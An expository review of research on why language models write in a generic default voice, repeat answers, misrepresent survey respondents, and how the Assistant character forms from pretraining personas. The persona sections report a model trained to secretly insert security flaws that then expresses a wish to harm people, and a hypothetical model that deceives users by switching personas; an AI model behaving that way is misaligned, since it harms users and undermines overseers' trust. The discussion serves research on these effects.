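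Raising the number of writing samples from two to ten made little difference. If the models were writing in an average style because they had too little evidence about the writer, more samples should have helped. But Wang and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, which could make a text more ordinary than the model's predictions.

They describe the imitations as defaulting to an average, generic tone, but their tests measure how far an imitation is from its target, and a text can be far from its target without being average.

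### An average or a separate voice

The distances between the Amazon reviews allow a rough check. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so independent sources of difference add up. Reviews by the same person are 0.197 apart because a person's writing varies from one review to the next. Reviews by two different people are 0.175 farther apart, and each person's departure from the average style contributes half of that. A writer with an exactly average style contributes nothing, so that writer's reviews should be about $0.197+0.087=0.284$ from anybody else's. A generic review should therefore be closer to the target than a review by another real person.

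Most of the imitations were much farther away. Claude Opus 4.5's average distance was 0.377, and the four models farther away than Gemini and Claude averaged between 0.43 and 0.49. If GPT 5.2 ignored the samples completely and its reviews vary from each other as much as one person's do, its distance of 0.449 puts the centre of its style about 1.4 times as far from the human average as a typical reviewer's. If it partly followed the samples, its own style must be even farther out. These estimates are approximate because the reference distances come from the whole pool rather than the 100 chosen reviewers. Still, they suggest that GPT 5.2 writes like one more author with an unusual style rather than a blend of the reviewers.

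The frequency of particular words and constructions supports the same conclusion, since an average of many writers' rates can't exceed the highest of them. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a study by Reinhart and colleagues in which post-trained models used present participial clauses ("smiling at the crowd, she sat down") two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often.

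Models cause a similar shift when they edit people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human essays. The revisions had 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and 57 to 90% more adjectives than the originals, and the changes were almost as large when the models were asked for minimal edits. If the models had pulled the essays toward the group's average, they would have added pronouns to some and removed them from others, with little overall change.

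However, averaging over a different population could produce such a shift. Web text as a whole may be more formal than student essays or product reviews, so a model that blended everyone in its training data could write both too formally. This explanation is reasonable for the pronouns, but much less so for a hundredfold excess of "palpable".

### What a plot can't show

Gupta and Ishihara also plotted the reviews in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar texts close together. For most models, the imitations formed clusters separate from the human reviews. This is only weak evidence of a separate voice, because distances in t-SNE plots are unreliable.

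Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same amount to every squared distance between points leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged, so strongly and barely separated clusters can produce identical plots. They also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and found that it often drew distant outliers inside a cluster. A tight group of blended texts in the middle of the human texts could therefore appear as a separate cluster, because its members are each other's nearest neighbours.

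A classifier that uses the full vectors avoids the distortion. Gupta and Ishihara trained one to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart, and it was right 87% of the time. The ambiguity remains, because the classifier could do this whether a model's texts lay outside the human ones or in a tight group at their centre. A version based on word counts did equally well, but its most useful features included several contractions twice, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from typography.

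A measurement in the full space would have to separate two quantities. Let $m$ be the average position of human writers, $t$ the position of the target writer and $g$ the average position of a model's imitations of that writer. Fitting

$$g=m+d+b\,(t-m)$$

across many writers gives an offset $d$, which is the same for every target, and a slope $b$, which measures how far the imitations follow the target. Perfect imitation has $d=0$ and $b=1$. A blend has $d=0$ and a slope near 0, while a separate default voice has a large $d$. A model can also have both a large offset and a high slope, if it follows each writer's habits but adds the same habits of its own every time.

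*emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human and 800 model-written essays on the same topics. The average distance in style was 0.348 between human essays and 0.089 between the models' essays, although the content of the two sets varied about equally. Either a blend of authors or a default voice could explain the small spread in the models' style, so measuring variation alone isn't enough to tell which it is.

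### Base models and assistants

If a default voice came from predicting text, base models should have it too. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of 500 British texts and compared the models' continuations with the rest of each text. They used 67 linguistic features to score style on six scales, including how narrative a text is and how much its references depend on the situation.

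The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched the human texts most closely. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the first and second parts of those texts. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did well. Most post-trained models shifted in the same directions, towards denser information and more explicit references. On two of the scales, some continuations by the post-trained version of Llama scored nearly the same even though the originals differed. Temperature had no systematic effect, so sampling settings are unlikely to be the main cause.

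The comparison is imperfect because the base models only had to continue the text, whereas the post-trained models needed an instruction to keep them from summarizing or analyzing it, as they otherwise tended to do, the same researchers explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). The wording of such instructions can also affect the result. GPT-3.5's style changed considerably when Milička and colleagues gave it the long system prompt from ChatGPT instead of a short one.

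Their overall score also can't detect blending, because it averages the shifts across texts. A model that made narrative texts less narrative and other texts more narrative could score near zero. The good scores of base models are evidence against a strong default voice, but they don't show whether those models shift individual writers' styles toward the average.

The main evidence that language models blend authors comes from *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025), which compared the grammar of 12 *New York Times* writers with that of six models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) identifies the six as base models. The writers differed more from each other than from the models. Zamaraeva and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models write like an average author.

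But each model's texts were continuations of articles by many different journalists. A model that imitated each journalist perfectly would also look average once its texts were pooled. To detect blending, researchers would have to compare the model's continuations of one journalist's articles with its continuations of another's. The models' pooled texts also differed in grammar from the journalists' pooled texts, so even these base models had some offset.

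Base models also fall short at imitating individuals on social media. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, asked nine models to reply to posts as particular users would. Even with the best prompts, a classifier could generally tell the base models' replies from human ones with 75 to 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Post-trained models were easier to detect. Showing the models ten of a user's replies helped, but describing the user's personality and style did not. The 70-billion-parameter base model was no more convincing than the small ones, which suggests that size wasn't the main limit. Pagan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, so the classifier may have partly detected the effects of that setting rather than errors in the models' predictions.

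Experiments that change only the training give the clearest evidence about post-training. Preference training, a common method, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that ideal preference training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If the model matched human writing beforehand, any difference in reward between answers moves it away from human writing.

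Small preferences can add up to a style that hardly anyone has. Suppose ten traits each occur independently in 20% of human texts. About one human text in 10 million then has all ten. If training triples the odds of each trait, each appears in 43% of the model's texts, and about one in 4,800 of those texts has all ten.

Yuan and colleagues tested this using only answers written by people. They first trained two models to match these answers, then applied preference training using pairs of the same answers. In all four combinations of model and data set, the generated answers moved away from the human ones, so exposure to machine-written text can't have been the cause. In a separate experiment, they took models that had already been post-trained and trained them directly on human answers, without favouring the preferred ones. This brought the length and variety of the models' answers closer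 to human values, and more consistently than prompts describing an ordinary forum user did. Much of the default voice is therefore reversible. However, they compared the answers with those of a whole population, so the models may still be unable to write like a particular person in it.

Post-training probably accounts for most of the offset in current assistants, since the offset is weak in the best base models and preference training alone can produce one. Prediction errors account for some of the remaining failure, as the replies on social media suggest, but these studies differ too much in their models and tests to give a percentage. Repeating the Amazon test with a base model at temperature 1 would give a better estimate. Comparing losses, as suggested for Lee's exam answers, would avoid generating text. If a base model has picked up a person's style from three reviews, it should predict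 that person's real fourth review better after those three than after three by someone else, even if the assistant built from it never writes in that style.

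## Repeated answers to open-ended questions

Assistants have default ideas as well as a default voice. When users ask for a metaphor about time, most models nearly always compare it to a river. Millions of people wrote the training text, and an ideal predictor of those people would give answers as varied as theirs.

### The average answer and the commonest answer

Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate a policy 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other 40 rate it 2. An ideal predictor gives a 6 in 60% of its samples and a 2 in the rest, because the mixture prediction averages people's probabilities rather than their answers. A model that averaged the answers would give about 4 every time, a rating that nobody chose. A *mode-seeking* model gives the most common answer, 6, every time, which matches the view of 60 people but omits the view of the other 40.

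A model that always writes "time is a river" is mode-seeking, because no metaphor lies halfway between that and "time is a thief". In the terms used earlier, this is narrowing, not capacity blending.

Some repetition is correct. If a share $p_i$ of people would give answer $i$, two independent answers match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. If half of people choose a river, 30% a thief and 20% a weaver, 38% of pairs should match.

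Researchers can use prediction loss to detect mode-seeking without counting ideas. An ideal predictor has the same average loss on human text as on its own samples, because both come from the same distribution. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) compared these two losses on Reddit conversations. The base version of Qwen3 14B had a loss of 3.7 bits per token on people's replies and 4.4 on its own, so its samples were somewhat too random. The post-trained version had a loss of 6.4 bits on people's replies and only 1.7 on its own, so it concentrated its probability on replies that people seldom write. Only the post-trained version was told to act as the user, which may account for some of the difference.

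### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. It measured similarity by the cosine between the answers' embedding vectors, which is 1 for identical texts. For the 25 models it describes in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

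For comparison, answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, since any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and usually a length and tone. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs answering the same question with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32% of them exceeding 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times that share. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the different-question pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

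The two groups also disagree about the metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each metaphor directly. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 new answers from 15 models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. One idea therefore dominates, alongside many rare ones. This correction makes the repetition look worse, because about 81% of random pairs from the original answers would both mention a river.

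The repetition is real, but we don't know how it compares with repetition among people. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but left them out because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested.

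Rewording the prompt reduces repetition somewhat. With the most effective rewordings, such as asking for the work of a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

### Favourites from pretraining

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training and reinforcement learning follow. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured the similarity of answers to Jiang and colleagues' questions after each stage in two model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly.

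The threshold of 0.7 means little by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model and found about that much similarity between different ideas. Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more informative because the researchers counted the ideas.

They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary instructions and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [something]" but avoided the five test topics and any comparison likely to favour a particular answer. One answer was still clearly the most common for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, while the metaphors for hope were more varied. Since these common answers were absent from the fine-tuning data, they must have come from pretraining.

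They then added one example metaphor for each test topic. When the example was the model's favourite, the favourite's share rose to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. When it was the model's sixth most common metaphor, that metaphor's share reached only 1 to 12%. An implausible example, "time is a sandwich", had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of samples. Repeating the sandwich example five to seven times did teach the model to use it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one, which is too strong given the result with repeated examples. The model behaves as if it had a prior favouring common answers, so that it takes more evidence to shift it to a rare one.

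They also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the same prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama's answer was a river 87% of the time, OLMo 3 7B's was a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3 8B's was a thief 76% of the time. Starting the prompt with three well-known metaphors also produced strong favourites, and replacing those with metaphors about nature moved the answers toward mist, seeds and fog.

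Fortier and colleagues take this as evidence that the collapse is already latent in the base model. An ideal predictor would do the same thing after learning more about the author. "Sure! Happy to help." suggests a chatbot, and a list of clichés suggests someone collecting clichés. Both kinds of author are more predictable than people in general, so the forecast should narrow. The base model can therefore imitate a repetitive author without being repetitive in general. Recent pretraining data probably includes many chatbot answers, which would make chatbots easy to imitate.

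### The part played by post-training data

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the later training a larger role. They compared three routes from the same Olmo 3 7B base model on 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries and stories. The Think route trains a model to reason before it answers, using examples from two teacher models. The Instruct route uses examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without example answers or preference training. The table shows the change in the average distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

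| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct model was fine-tuned from the Think model that had just lost 62% of its diversity. The broader examples restored a median of 40% of that loss. This is hard to reconcile with Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that changes after pretraining can do little about the repetition. Yuan and colleagues found that further training on human answers made assistants' answers more varied, as described in the previous section, which is also evidence against that suggestion.

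The studies disagree most clearly about preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found that it removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct model, over a third of what was left after the first stage, whereas Fortier and colleagues saw only a modest change. The disagreement is partly a matter of scale, since a rise in similarity from 0.80 to 0.85 looks small but cuts the distance between answers by a quarter. The tasks also differ, since Karouzos and colleagues found the largest effects of preference training in summaries and reasoning about code, while Fortier and colleagues used open-ended questions. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, which makes every model's answers less varied and could change the apparent size of each stage's effect.

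The two studies mostly measure different things about the origin of the repetition. Fortier and colleagues' metaphors show which answer is most common, which depends largely on pretraining. Karouzos and colleagues measure how much variety remains, which depends heavily on the data used after pretraining. The RL-Zero result fits both accounts, because a model that never learns from an assistant's example answers is less likely to repeat the answers assistants usually give.

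Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, so most of that loss came from removing mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. The post-trained models' stories varied much less than the base model's, but a language model used as a judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

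Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed the Think models' reasoning, but this did not restore variety to the models' answers. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. Their experiment shows this for suppressing reasoning, but they didn't test the kind of rewording that helped in Schaeffer and colleagues' study.

### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys provide the human baseline that the metaphors lack. Researchers give a model a description such as "a 45-year-old Republican", ask it the survey's questions and compare its answers with those of real respondents. People who fit the same description can differ widely, so a correct forecast should usually be spread across several answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hu and Collier in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the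 variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

Models overstate how much a label such as party reveals about a person's answers. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the demographic profiles of respondents to three American surveys. The spread of the models' answers within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human spread, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among people. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in the human ones.

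Uncertainty about the respondent can't explain these correlations. The two open models answered each question separately, so they had no earlier answers to stay consistent with. An ideal predictor in that position would in effect draw a new person with the same label for each question, and its answers would normally be less correlated than a real person's.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found even less variety among simulated Koreans. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for real people. On eight questions with two possible positions, the share of simulated people taking each position differed from the survey results by an average of 30 percentage points when the model received only demographic labels. Choosing every answer by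 coin toss would have given an average error of only 9 points, because the public was fairly evenly divided on most of the questions.

These models did not reliably choose even the public's most common view. When asked which of two policies on low birth rates was better, 56% of real respondents chose economic support, but only 15% of simulated respondents did. In the main test, Jang and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates any lean in its forecast. But the average error was still 31 points when they sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, using full life descriptions.

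### Labels and life stories

In Jang and colleagues' main test, a full narrative profile of a person did not improve predictions over four demographic labels. The average error was 31 points with the profile, 30 with the labels and 41 with no description. A longer description gives the model more evidence about the person, so it should reduce the error if the model uses that evidence.

Kang obtained somewhat better results with base models. The models wrote life stories in reply to "Tell me about yourself", and Kang matched the stories to real respondents by their probable demographics. Error here is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. On a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.227 with a matched story and the labels, and 0.238 or 0.254 with labels alone, depending on the format. Two random halves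 of the human sample differed by 0.057, so adding the story removed only about 6% of the avoidable error left by the better label format. With another base model, Mixtral, a short biography made of labels beat the matched stories on two later surveys.

The choice between a base model and an assistant mattered far more. The post-trained version of Llama 3 70B had a distance of at least 0.413 on the 2016 survey, whatever description it received.

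Stories helped more when the questions depended on group membership. Kang asked simulated Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on traits such as honesty and intelligence. Among real people, the two sides' ratings of Democrats differed by 1.63 points. With labels alone, the base model Mistral Small produced a difference of only 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the wording. The difference rose to 1.00 with short life stories and 1.02 with simulated interviews about five times as long. The model could evidently represent partisans more distinctly than it did with labels alone, so capacity blending alone does not explain its weak response to the labels.

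GPT-4o, a post-trained model, made a different error on the same questions. It received written reflections on each simulated person and reasoned about how that person would answer. Its difference between the parties was 1.26 points, but dividing this by the reported effect size implies that opinions within each party varied only about half as much as people's. The five base models with interviews understated the difference between parties, but the same rough calculation puts their spread within each party at 0.95 to 1.4 times the human spread.

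An invented life story can make simulated people more varied, but unlike a real interview, it adds no facts about a particular respondent. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work by J. S. Park and colleagues, whose simulated individuals reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey when the model was given an interview with the actual person, and 0.74 when it was given only demographics. These scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that descriptions built from unrelated data rarely beat basic demographics, while a longer history of a group's survey answers improved predictions for new questions.

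### Variety that stays with the person

Random answers can match the spread of opinions in a population without imitating its individual members. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, telling the models to hold mixed views and adding life stories. These changes reduced the excessive correlations, but the simulated people then contradicted themselves. For one of the open models, answers were only 33 to 59% as consistent between two rounds of questions as those of real people asked ten days apart. Making the answers more consistent pushed the simulated members of each party back toward that party's most typical opinions.

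Part of this inconsistency comes from asking each question separately. Even an ideal predictor would give inconsistent answers if it were given only the label and not its earlier answers. To answer consistently, it needs either those earlier answers in the prompt or enough detail to identify one kind of person.

Bang and colleagues supplied that detail by giving each simulated person a random but fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and some departures from the party line. They then adjusted the simulated answers to match how each party's members had answered each question in a separate half of the human sample. Consistency rose to 95% of the human level, and the error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

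Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, also choose the author before generating the text. Their method randomly draws a description of a kind of person and an example of human writing, using probabilities learned from the population's texts. The model then continues from both. On reviews and news articles, this method scored 28% better than the strongest alternative on a standard measure of how closely generated texts match the range of human ones. Their model was an assistant, so some of the variety missing from its ordinary answers was still available when the prompt specified a different author each time.

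## The assistant character built from many speakers

A chatbot is supposed to be the same speaker in every conversation. But its model is continuing a transcript in which a user and an "Assistant" take turns, so it has to infer what kind of speaker the Assistant is. Before chatbots became common, hardly any training text came from such a speaker. Developers first supplied evidence about the Assistant in the prompt. In 2021, for example, Amanda Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Developers now supply most of this evidence through post-training.

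### Training as evidence about a speaker

Marks and colleagues call their account of this process the *persona selection model*. A *persona* is the set of traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's texts. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant resembles. If the examples pair user messages $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives persona $k$ a weight proportional to

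$$\text{prior}_k\prod_i p_k(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The result is still a distribution over personas, and the conversation narrows it further. *R$^2$A* (2026) writes the model's behaviour as an average over persona states, the same form as the mixture prediction.

This account makes sense of some odd results. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, and its answers in unrelated conversations began to express a desire to harm people. A programmer who secretly adds such flaws is more likely to express that desire. The same code did not have this effect when the training prompts openly requested flawed code, because the request explained the flaws. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the 19th century.

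A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model trained on such code could have stayed harmless. Marks replied that the insecure code in the training examples looks deliberate, and that no similar argument would work for the bird example.

Enough examples can outweigh a low prior, so base rates alone don't determine the outcome. It also depends on which kind of programmer is more likely to write each example. Researchers could check this in advance by prompting a base model with a description of each kind of programmer and comparing its loss on the same code.

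*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories whose characters reacted differently to the same trigger, such as an instruction forbidding something. The assistant then tended to react like whichever character most resembled an assistant. The effect also appeared in base models prompted with examples of a persona, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

### Where the character stops explaining the behaviour

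Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully the Assistant's character explains what the system does, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas in a way that serves an aim none of them has.

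An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor. The user's message offers a pleasant task if a coin lands on heads and a harmful one if it lands on tails, and breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued one such message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences should make no difference, because the user is reporting the coin flip. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, which would mean the model is failing to keep the Assistant and the user apart.

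They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that come from no persona, although they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more sceptical and calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour.

### One speaker or pieces of many

Nobody in the training data had the Assistant's mix of broad knowledge, constant patience and awareness of being an AI, so the model must have combined traits from several speakers to some extent. The word "selection" can mislead here because it suggests that training picks out one existing speaker.

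Traits from several speakers can combine into a coherent new character. An assistant with a doctor's knowledge and a teacher's patience is coherent if it shows both traits wherever they are relevant. The character is inconsistent if the model instead imitates different speakers in different situations, such as a careful doctor on medical questions and an evasive salesman when a user points out its mistakes. Observing the assistant in one situation would then reveal little about how it behaves in another.

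Marks and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead people. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to imitate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is lying, but the system as a whole still deceives the user.

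In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) worry that ordinary training produces a patchwork character whose values nobody intended. They define a persona as the part of the text-generating process that persists across one speaker's documents. The speaker's behaviour can still vary between situations, such as writing formally at work and casually to friends, as long as the persona and the situation together predict it.

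### Traits in early checkpoints

If post-training builds the Assistant from existing material, the base model should already contain it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. For each trait, they had the model continue descriptions of characters with and without it, then calculated a direction for editing the model's internal state, as Karvonen did for chess skill.

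Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. The traits developed at different times, and the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final direction for the same trait, but two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near 0. In a second model, Apertus 8B, evil directions taken from checkpoints through most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version, though directions for the other traits generally still worked.

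Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training draws on traits formed in pretraining instead of building new ones. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that classifiers could detect emotion in the internal states of base models as well as post-trained ones. These results concern single traits, which many speakers share, so the results would look the same whether post-training had selected one speaker, combined traits into a new one, or assembled a patchwork.

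### Writing the assistant into the training text

Minder and colleagues tried to avoid a patchwork character by putting one consistent speaker into the pretraining data. They wrote a constitution setting out the values they wanted and had another model follow it when writing first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half benign. A special marker before each comment signalled the change of speaker. The comments averaged 53 tokens each and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

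The main experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in its final stage, and one at both times. Two control models had no comments, and one of these also did not learn from the harmful documents. All five then received the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations written to express the same persona.

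Early comments had the largest effect on the models' values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained on them throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late, and 18 points less often than the ordinary control. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the controls and the late model ranked learning and creativity highest.

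In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the first two differences were only about 4 and 2 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. But the experiments differed in both model size and amount of data, and the larger effect could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. The researchers also measured the models' choices from the probabilities of the answer options, so the models might act differently when writing freely.

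The early comments helped with the dilemmas only if post-training used answers in the same persona's voice. Using the same marker in post-training made little difference. The model apparently identified the speaker more from the content and style of the answers than from the marker.

A further test removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, so some of what it had learned about the speaker in pretraining carried over to the assistant. The ordinary control never cited them because it had never seen them.

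In the smaller experiment, the model given third-person comments followed the constitution about as closely as the control did. This suggests that describing values to the model is not enough, and that it has to learn them as traits of a speaker. The result may also have occurred because the third-person comments didn't match the first-person style of the post-training answers.

The experiment by Minder and colleagues shows that pretraining can shift an assistant's values. They also conclude that post-training cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining, but they tested only one kind of post-training and no reinforcement learning, which is too little to support so broad a claim. Nor did they measure whether the early comments made the assistant more consistent across situations, so their results don't establish that the ordinary assistant is an inconsistent mix of speakers.

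### What a model gains by pooling speakers

Drawing on many speakers also has an advantage, because no single person has faced every question that users ask an assistant. If careful people in different fields share recognizable features, a model can learn those features and apply them to a new question.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this with artificial arithmetic in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. Seven invented speakers wrote equations, each beginning with the speaker's name. The researchers trained small transformers on these equations, then tested how the models completed equations with the fourth operator for speakers whose training equations had never included it.

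In one version of the data, speakers A and B were mostly truthful on all four operators, and C was mostly untruthful on all four. Speaker G appeared with only three operators and was truthful on each, while D was untruthful on those three. The model predicted that G would be truthful on the fourth operator and that D would be untruthful on it.

In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The training data still included true equations for every operator, but truthful answers no longer came from a recognizable group. The model now predicted that G would be untruthful on the fourth operator, because the known speaker most similar to G was untruthful there.

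An ideal predictor would also generalize only when the data justify it. If speakers who are truthful on three operators are nearly always truthful on the fourth, it should expect G to be too. Such generalization differs from capacity blending because the model kept separate predictions for D and G and used the pool only to fill in what it had not observed. The second version shows how limited evidence could produce a patchwork if the model copies the nearest speaker in each unfamiliar situation.

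The model computed both answers whichever speaker it was imitating. Linear probes recovered the true answer for the fourth operator with at least 92% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%, compared with less than 50% for unrelated operations. Like the chess model that predicted beginners' blunders, this model could output a false answer while its internal state still contained the true one.

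The experiment named the speaker, which made recognition easy. In a test on ordinary text, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early assistant, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. Human judges rated 32% of its answers to unrelated questions as truthful before this training and 58% after. Some of this gain may be superficial, because many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often right. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

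### Prompts and internal edits on one scale

If a model keeps a posterior over personas, the effects of changing its starting point and giving it more evidence should combine in a simple way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. They gave the model evidence by including in the prompt up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a particular persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They changed its starting point by adding a direction associated with that persona to its internal state.

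Their formula for the natural log odds of the persona against everything else is

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{other})}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the edit. The constant $b$ is the log odds before either. Under exact Bayesian updating with equally informative examples, $\alpha$ would be 0. A value between 0 and 1 means that each further example counts for less, like the discount that Gupta and colleagues found for coin flips.

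With $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the persona's probability is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. An edit with $am=2$ would raise the probability after 16 examples to 50%. The edit adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior. A small change in either the edit or the prompt shifts the probability a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%.

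Predictions for edit strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers across five personas. The predicted number of examples needed to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed number. These results strongly support the additive form, although the formula has four fitted constants and the researchers did not use constants from one persona to predict another. The additive form also held only for moderate edits, and in some other models, including Phi-4-mini, edits had no clear effect.

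Bigelow and colleagues considered only two alternatives at a time, the persona and its absence. A patchwork of speakers that happened to give the right answers to these statements would fit the curve as well as the persona would.

After post-training, models seem to have a particularly strong prior that the Assistant is speaking. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write short summaries as 22 characters, then asked the Assistant whether it had written each one. It answered "me" with 89% probability for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's. When the model read a character's text as the Assistant, it gave the text low probability at first and higher probability as evidence for the other speaker accumulated.

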